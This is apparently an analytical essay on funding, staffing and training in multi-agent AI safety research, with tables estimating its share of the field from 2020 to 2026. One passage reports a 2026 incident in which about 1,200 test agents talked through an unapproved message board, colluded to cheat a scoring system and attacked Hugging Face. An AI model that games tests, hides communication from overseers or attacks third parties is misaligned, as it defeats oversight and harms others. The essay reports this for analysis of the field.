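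The foundation has also paid for places in other organisations' programmes. It lists $34,147 for Jinyeop Song and Zora Che to attend MATS, but its 2024 accounts record £54,544. That was twice as much at the year-end exchange rate, so the lower figure is probably the price of one place. Song measured how much power language-model agents acquire in test environments. Che studied how well models judge what they and other models know, and also became one of the first PhD fellows.

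### What became of the center's summer fellows

Summer fellows at the Center on Long-Term Risk spend about two months on a research question with a supervisor. The center currently pays them £4,925 a month. It made 13 offers from 174 applications in 2023 and ten from 219 in 2024 (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Summer Research Fellowship 2025*, 2025). In 2025 it planned to take only two to four fellows because it had too few mentors.

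The Center on Long-Term Risk names 65 fellows from 2020 to 2026. The table sorts them by their latest known job or research, based on staff lists, fellowship announcements and the papers discussed in the previous section. Fellows whose only known work is the project they began during the fellowship count as unknown.

| Year | Fellows | Multi-agent safety | Other AI safety | Other work | Unknown |
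|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2021 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 2022 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2023 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2024 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2025 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2026 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 65 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 51 |

The eight people in multi-agent safety are:

- Anthony DiGiovanni (2020), who leads the center's research on safe Pareto improvements
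- Emery Cooper (2020), lead author of the paper on programs that simulate each other
- Lewis Hammond (2021), the Cooperative AI Foundation's research director
- Julia Karbing (2021), a doctoral student at Oxford working on multi-agent security
- Nicolas Macé (2021), who joined the center and co-wrote its 2024 paper on renegotiation, but has since left the staff
- James Faville (2022), an affiliate of the center who works partly on AI conflict
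- Nathaniel Sauerberg (2022), a doctoral student in Texas
- Hannah Erlebach (2023), one of the foundation's first PhD fellows

A few of the other classifications are debatable. For example, Mia Taylor (2022) led the project on spite, but she is counted under "other AI safety" because most of the center's empirical research was about single models.

At least 8 of 57 fellows (14%) went on to work on multi-agent safety, excluding the 2026 fellows, who finished only this summer. If every untraced fellow did too, the share would be 89%. The true share is probably much closer to 14%, because the field is small and most people in it would appear in its papers and announcements, though some might not, especially those working inside companies.

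The zeros under "other work" are misleading because organisations in the field rarely report on people who leave it. The center has told donors that former fellows moved to the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, which work on AI safety, and to Rethink Priorities and Longview Philanthropy, which cover a wider range of causes. Some of the 51 fellows whose later work is unknown are therefore doing work that the center would consider useful, though not necessarily on multi-agent problems.

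Seven of the 33 Center on Long-Term Risk fellows from 2020 to 2022 went into multi-agent safety, compared with one of the 24 from 2023 to 2025. The later fellows have had less time to finish degrees and publish, but the center's priorities also changed. Its 2025 call included "multi-agent dynamics" among three main areas for experiments, but its *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) focuses on the personas of language models, with safe Pareto improvements as a secondary option. Fewer recent fellows are therefore likely to work on AI conflict, even if they all stay in research.

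### Did the fellowship change their careers?

Hammond's career is the most visible success. He was already a doctoral student when he became a fellow in 2021. He then returned to his degree and began working part-time for the Cooperative AI Foundation, where he became acting executive director and, in 2023, research director. He says the fellowship let him explore topics he would not have had time for during his doctorate. It may well have helped him get work at the foundation, which the center had also helped set up, but a researcher with his background could have been hired there without the fellowship.

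The fellowship probably made more difference to Karbing, whose background was in economics and philosophy. Afterwards she split her time between community building and studying on her own, with a grant from the CLR Fund, and then began a machine-learning doctorate at Oxford. She has said the fellowship made her much more confident in her ability to do research.

All eight people the table lists in multi-agent safety have worked for, or received support from, an organisation that Macroscopic Ventures funds. This is partly because those organisations publish most of the staff lists and announcements used to trace people. Their careers are therefore weak evidence that trainees can find work in the area without Macroscopic's funding. If that funding ended, some of them might have to move to another subject.

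The fellowship also works as an extended job trial. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship*, most of the researchers the center hired over a four-year period had been fellows. The center describes what seven former fellows did next. Three of them (Macé, Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke) joined its staff, but by November 2026 only Warncke was still there.

Training can produce useful research even when the trainee leaves. Tan developed the work that became inoculation prompting during his fellowship in 2025, and two months of his stipend would have cost less than £10,000. Anthropic has since tested the method, but inoculation prompting is not research on AI conflict.

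At the current stipend, two months' pay for all 57 fellows from 2020 to 2025 would come to about £560,000, or £70,000 for each of the eight known to have gone into multi-agent safety. That is less than the Oxford grant paid for one year of a postdoctoral researcher. The £70,000 figure understates the cost per additional researcher because it leaves out supervisors' time, travel and visas, and because some of the eight would have entered the field anyway. It could also overstate that cost, because some of the 43 fellows whose later work is unknown may have entered the field too.

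### What a survey can show

The foundation's main evidence on careers comes from its 2024 summer school. Tilli reported that 74% of attendees said the event had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI, which is 34 people if all 46 answered. The figure suggests that the school was worth attending and discouraged few people.

Attendees' answers about whether the summer school increased their interest are weak evidence of what they did later. Most had just started a PhD in a related subject or hoped to start one soon, so they were already interested. Enthusiasm after a few days with like-minded people may also fade when a student has to choose a supervisor or a job. Chris Leong, for instance, attended the summer school and several other programmes, but has since moved to research on AI advisers that help people act wisely, according to ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*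 (2025). The question can also miss successes, because someone already fully committed might truthfully report no increase.

Asking people where they work a year or more later would be better. MATS did this in 2025 and received 123 replies from former participants. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the programme's data, warns that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. Suppose 40 of 100 former participants are still in the field. If three-quarters of them reply but only a quarter of the 60 who left do, the survey gets 30 replies from people who stayed and 15 from people who left. Two-thirds would then appear to have stayed, when the true share was 40%.

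The foundation could avoid this problem by looking up every participant after one, three and five years, whether or not they reply, and sorting their work by rules set in advance. To find out whether the training made the difference, it would also need to look up people who nearly got in. Of the 45 or so strong applicants in the first PhD round, about 29 received no offer and could serve as a comparison. Some of them will have found other funding, so the comparison would help donors learn what the fellowship adds to the opportunities students already have.

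The center is in an even better position to compare fellows with people who did almost as well on the same research test but did not get a place. In its 2025 and 2026 rounds, it paid applicants who reached the third stage £350 to complete the test, which took about eight hours.

If 12 of the foundation's 16 fellows and 15 of the 29 other strong candidates stayed in the field, the shares would be 75% and 52%. That would suggest that the fellowship kept about four extra people in the field, but a gap of that size between such small groups could easily be due to chance. The foundation would need to combine several years of results to tell whether the fellowship made a difference.

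## Has the area's share of AI safety money and people grown?

The complaint in 2020 was that people working on AI safety gave most of their attention to single systems. Extra money for multi-agent safety since then would not answer that complaint if the rest of AI safety grew faster. A better test is whether multi-agent safety's share of the field's money, people and papers has risen.

### Money

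There seems to be no reliable total for AI safety spending in 2020, so it has to be estimated from earlier and later figures. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* put the total at about $9 million in 2017. A reader's tally on the page *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, apparently for 2024, comes to $189 million, or $159 million without the AI companies. Steady growth from $9 million to $159 million would be about 51% a year and would put 2020 spending at roughly $31 million.

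The funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $550 million in 2025, including $400 million from Coefficient Giving. The total may include some money twice, because a few of the funders also give to each other.

The multi-agent side could easily count the same dollar at the donor, at the Cooperative AI Foundation and at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Counting only what recipients spend avoids most of this. The narrow figure for 2025 then has three parts:

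- £0.25 million at the Center on Long-Term Risk, one-sixth of its planned budget
- £0.33 million at the Cooperative AI Foundation, assuming that it spent as much as in 2024 and that 19% was narrow, as with its published grants
- $0.6 million at the Carnegie Mellon lab, a fifth of Macroscopic's $3 million gift

That is about $1.35 million at $1.30 to the pound. The broad figure is $4.8 million, which includes all of both charities' spending plus the lab's $0.6 million. Both charities' figures include the foundation's £74,344 grant to the center, but counting it only once would lower the share by less than 0.02 percentage points.

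The only known budget for 2020 is the center's $994,000. In 2022, seven-ninths of the center's researchers were in its conflict group, and the same share of the 2020 budget is about $0.8 million.

| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety, without companies | $31m | $159m | $550m |
| Multi-agent safety, narrow | $0.8m | $3.4m | $1.35m |
| Narrow share | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.25% |
| Multi-agent safety, broad | $1.0m | $5.9m | $4.8m |
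| Broad share | 3.2% | 3.7% | 0.9% |

Narrow spending was higher in 2025 than in 2020, but its share of AI safety spending was about a tenth as large. The Center on Long-Term Risk's move to work on personas explains part of the drop after 2024, and Coefficient Giving's growth explains more of it. Without Coefficient Giving's $400 million, the 2025 shares would be 0.9% and 3.2%.

The drop is probably smaller than the table suggests. The 2025 total counts money when donors gave it, though recipients may spend a grant over several years, whereas AI Impacts tried to count money when the work happened. The totals also differ in scope. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* includes an estimate of $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy in 2024. Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving is unlikely to have grown sixfold in a year, so the bulletin probably counts more kinds of work.

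Coefficient Giving may also fund some multi-agent work not counted in the narrow figure. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of research agendas, lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of tools for aligning several AI systems but gives no amount.

| Assumption | Narrow share |
|---|---|
| 2020, as above | 2.5% |
| 2020, if the field spent $60m | 1.3% |
| 2020, if the field spent $20m | 3.9% |
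| 2025, as above | 0.25% |
| 2025, without the Carnegie Mellon lab, as general game theory | 0.14% |
| 2025, with two conflict researchers at the center instead of one | 0.3% |
| 2025, if recipients spent only half of what donors gave | 0.5% |
| 2025, with all of the foundation's spending | 0.6% |
| 2025, if 1% of Coefficient Giving's grants went to this area | 1.0% |
| 2025, with all four favourable changes | 2.7% |

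The 2025 share reaches the central estimate for 2020 only with at least three of the favourable changes: halving the field's spending, counting all of the foundation's spending and adding 1% of Coefficient Giving's grants. Together these raise it to 2.6%. The share is therefore much more likely to have fallen than risen, though the size of the fall is uncertain.

The new programmes of 2026 do less for the area's share than their size suggests, because the bulletin forecasts that its funders will give about $1.8 billion that year. If the whole $10 million joint fund counted towards 2026 and other narrow spending stayed the same, the narrow share would be about 0.6%. Adding a third of ARIA's £49.8 million to the broad count would bring the broad share to about 2%. Both figures are based on promises and forecasts, and the joint fund will pay out most of its money after 2026.

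### People

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) gives the best estimate of AI safety staff over time, counting 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active technical organisations. It estimates growth of 21% a year, which implies about 233 people in 2020 and 731 in 2026. The shares below exclude the roughly 500 people it counts in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work.

The figure for 2020 is almost certainly too high. The analysis assumes that every organisation has had its 2025 staff since the year it opened, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The figure for 2025 may be too low. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that each revision had raised the numbers for past years, and suggested that the current count should be 50–100% higher because it was missing people.

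The Center on Long-Term Risk budgeted for 7.4 full-time equivalents in 2020, of which seven-ninths, or about six, were for work on AI conflict. Estimates for 2026, excluding companies, range from 5 to 14 people. The low estimate includes one person at the center, three at the foundation and one on the foundation's narrow grants. The high estimate includes two at the center, five at the foundation, one on its grants and six at Carnegie Mellon. Companies add an estimated 6 to 35 people.

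The broad estimate for 2020 is even rougher. The other two 2020 papers had ten authors, who count as five people on the assumption that they spent half their time on the subject. Adding the center's whole staff of about ten makes 15. For 2025, Arb Research's estimates for the agendas it groups as "Multi-agent first" add up to between 40 and 65.

| Count | 2020 | 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, without companies | 6 of 233 (2.6%) | 5–14 of 731 (0.7–1.9%) |
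| Narrow, with companies | 6 of 233 (2.6%) | 11–49 of 731 (1.5–6.7%) |
| Broad | 15 of 233 (6.4%) | 40–65 of 604 (6.6–10.8%) |

Outside companies, the narrow share of people appears to have fallen, though by less than the share of money. With companies included, it may have risen or fallen, since most of the high estimate is guesswork about staff whom companies don't name. If the field had only 120 people in 2020, the narrow share was 5% that year, which makes it harder to argue that the share has risen since.

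The apparent rise in the broad share is doubtful because it comes from dividing one survey's numbers by another's. Arb Research uses a wider definition of AI safety. Its estimates, which don't cover every agenda, add up to between 1,140 and 2,870 people, excluding over 500 who work on adjusting models' behaviour in ordinary training. The multi-agent group is 2.3–3.5% of that total. The two agendas closest to multi-agent safety, on theory and tools for aligning multiple AIs, have 20 to 25 people, or 0.9–1.8%. Those figures may be too high, because seven of the nine people named under tools also appear under theory.

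The rest of the group mostly covers other topics, such as making AI respect a social contract or the values of different cultures. The heading was new in 2025, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) already had a similar group, "Understand cooperation", with 21 to 110 people. That group included the Center on Long-Term Risk, which the 2025 edition lists under work on models' characters instead.

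Outsiders' staff estimates are only roughly right, judging by the center's own records. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, from around 2022, put the center at 5–10 full-time equivalents when it had about 14 staff, nine of them researchers. The 2024 review put it at 10–50 in a year when it averaged 17 staff.

### Papers

Arb Research lists 772 papers and posts under its research agendas for the year to November 2025. The multi-agent group has 62 of them (8%), and the two agendas on theory and tools have 24 (3%). About seven of the 24, judging by their titles, are directly about harm or conflict between AI systems, which is roughly 1% of the whole list.

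These shares are higher than the same agendas' shares of people, but that is weak evidence that multi-agent researchers publish more. The reviewers listed only a selection of papers, after spending about two hours on each entry, and the same paper can appear under more than one agenda. One organisation also complained that its entry had listed three papers that did not exist.

There is no similar list for 2020, so the papers cannot show a trend. The closest is Critch and Krueger's review of five research agendas, which is too small a sample to give a percentage. Arb Research's review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the field grew and partly because the reviewers searched harder.

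### Has the need grown faster?

A shrinking share matters more if the problem has become more urgent. In 2020, researchers mostly studied interacting agents in games and simulations, and few AI agents outside finance acted for different people or organisations. By 2026, Microsoft had run a platform on which more than 100 agents each represented a different person, and Google DeepMind expected millions of agents from different organisations to deal with each other soon. There seems to be no public count of such agents, so their rate of growth is unknown.

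Under the logarithmic model of diminishing returns, the value of an extra dollar is the problem's importance divided by current spending on it. Narrow charitable spending rose by about 75% between 2020 and 2025, so an extra dollar does more good now than in 2020 if the problem's importance rose by more than that. An increase that large seems likely, since agents that trade, write code and use the internet have gone from rare to ordinary, but importance is a matter of judgement and can't be measured.

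An incident in July 2026 is the best evidence that groups of agents can already cause serious harm. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws, with each agent in its own sandbox. About 1,200 of them communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. According to Greenblatt (2026), a post summarising the investigation, they found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

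*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a study of the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The study was independent, but the researchers spent only six days in total at OpenAI, so it is not exhaustive.

The incident shows why testing agents one at a time is not enough. Separate sandboxes protect against an agent acting alone, but here one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. An agent that would have given up on its own could continue from where another had stopped.

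The incident is weaker evidence that research on AI conflict is needed. The agents all belonged to OpenAI, and the problem was that they cooperated too much, not that they failed to reach a bargain. OpenAI also had the authority to shut them all down. The joint fund of 2026 excludes solutions that depend on such authority, so some of the most direct remedies for this incident would not have qualified for its money.

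### The case that the area is still neglected

Funding and company practice both support the view that multi-agent safety is still neglected. The area receives a quarter of one percent of charitable money, and nearly all the safety tests in the company system cards that Anderson reviewed in August 2026 concerned single agents.

Companies and governments also work on multi-agent safety. Companies may already employ more people on it than charities do, and ARIA is spending public money on related tools. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of safety research priorities, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, and "Multi-Agent Stability" is one of its ten principles.

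Official attention does not necessarily lead to research, and the arguments against calling the area neglected are much stronger for some topics than for others. Companies have reasons to study agents that leak data or escape test environments, and the joint fund covers collusion and security. Little of the new money is for research on why agents fail to reach bargains or how to make their threats less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk also has far fewer people working on these questions than it had in 2022. The case that the area is neglected is therefore strongest for AI conflict, the subject of Clifton's 2020 agenda.

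### What university research does to the share

The opposite view is that multi-agent safety never lacked resources, because universities had studied game theory and multi-agent systems for decades. The usual surveys would miss most of that work. Arb Research, for example, searched for papers with terms such as "AI safety" or "AI alignment" in the title or abstract, and added the work of about 120 known safety researchers. This method would probably miss an economist's paper on bargaining between trading programs.

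But the surveys also leave out university research on single systems. AI Impacts excluded mainstream computer science research on verification (proving that a system behaves correctly) and control (keeping it within limits) because its relevance and cost were hard to assess. An estimate of the multi-agent share that includes university work should therefore include it in the total for the whole field too.

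Suppose universities spend $48 million a year on multi-agent research and $500 million on making single systems reliable. Adding only the multi-agent research would raise the broad share for 2025 from 0.9% to 8.8%. Adding both would raise it from 0.9% to 4.8%. If only a tenth of each is relevant to AI safety, adding that tenth would raise the share to 1.6%.

The objection has some merit, since the share rises in every version of this invented example. The example also shows that the answer depends mainly on how much of the university work is relevant. The work on programs that simulate each other needed new proofs, which supports Clifton's view that AI agents call for new theory, although the work also built on older results. Counting universities would also raise the 2020 share, so it does little to show that the share has grown since.

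### People or money?

Perhaps the area has enough money but too few people able to use it. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation turned down almost every research proposal while its reserves grew, and the Center on Long-Term Risk seems to have struggled to hire.

The training programmes, by contrast, had more promising applicants than places. The area seems to lack people who can lead a project now, though many want to learn. Donors can fund the training of some of them to become project leaders, but a doctorate takes years, so this won't produce results by 2027.

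All of AI safety is also short of people. Between 2020 and 2025, charitable money for the field grew about 18-fold on the estimates above, while technical staff grew about 2.6-fold. Charitable money in 2025 came to roughly $500,000 for each of the 1,100 people in the field, even though companies pay many of them. This shortage is therefore a reason to doubt what extra money can achieve anywhere in AI safety, but only a weak reason to prefer other topics to this one.

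### Should single-agent alignment come first?

A small share could also be the right one. If developers can't make a single system do what they want, agreements between systems may be worth little, because the systems may not do what their principals agreed to. The July incident fits this argument, since each agent that joined in was willing to cheat on a test, and agents unwilling to cheat would have had no use for the message board. In a 2020 reply to Critch, Paul Christiano went further and suggested that aligned systems could help people solve the remaining problems.

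Some researchers in the area have doubts about how much it will matter later. The Carnegie Mellon lab submitted a criticism of itself that appears in the 2024 review, saying that its theory of change "is not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

The main counterargument is that some failures can happen without a misaligned agent. In the dispute between the two companies, both agents do what their principals want and still waste 30 in a fight. Agents that fix prices may also please their owners. Jones's experiments suggest that better models alone may not make teams of agents as safe as single agents. Waiting also has a downside, because the protocols that companies are adopting now will be hard to replace.

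Someone who prioritizes single-agent alignment could still think multi-agent safety should get a larger share of the money. Moving one percent of 2025 AI safety spending, or $5.5 million, would more than double spending on multi-agent safety, broadly defined, from $4.8 million to $10.3 million. In the logarithmic model, this would add about 0.76 (ln(10.3/4.8)) times the importance of multi-agent safety and subtract about 0.01 times the importance of the rest of AI safety. The move is worthwhile if multi-agent safety is at least one seventy-fifth as important as the rest of AI safety combined.

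Someone could reject even that low bar by arguing that multi-agent work is useless until single-agent alignment succeeds. A more practical objection is that the area might not be able to absorb $5.5 million in a year. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation was prepared to award less than half that sum for new research and could not find enough suitable proposals.
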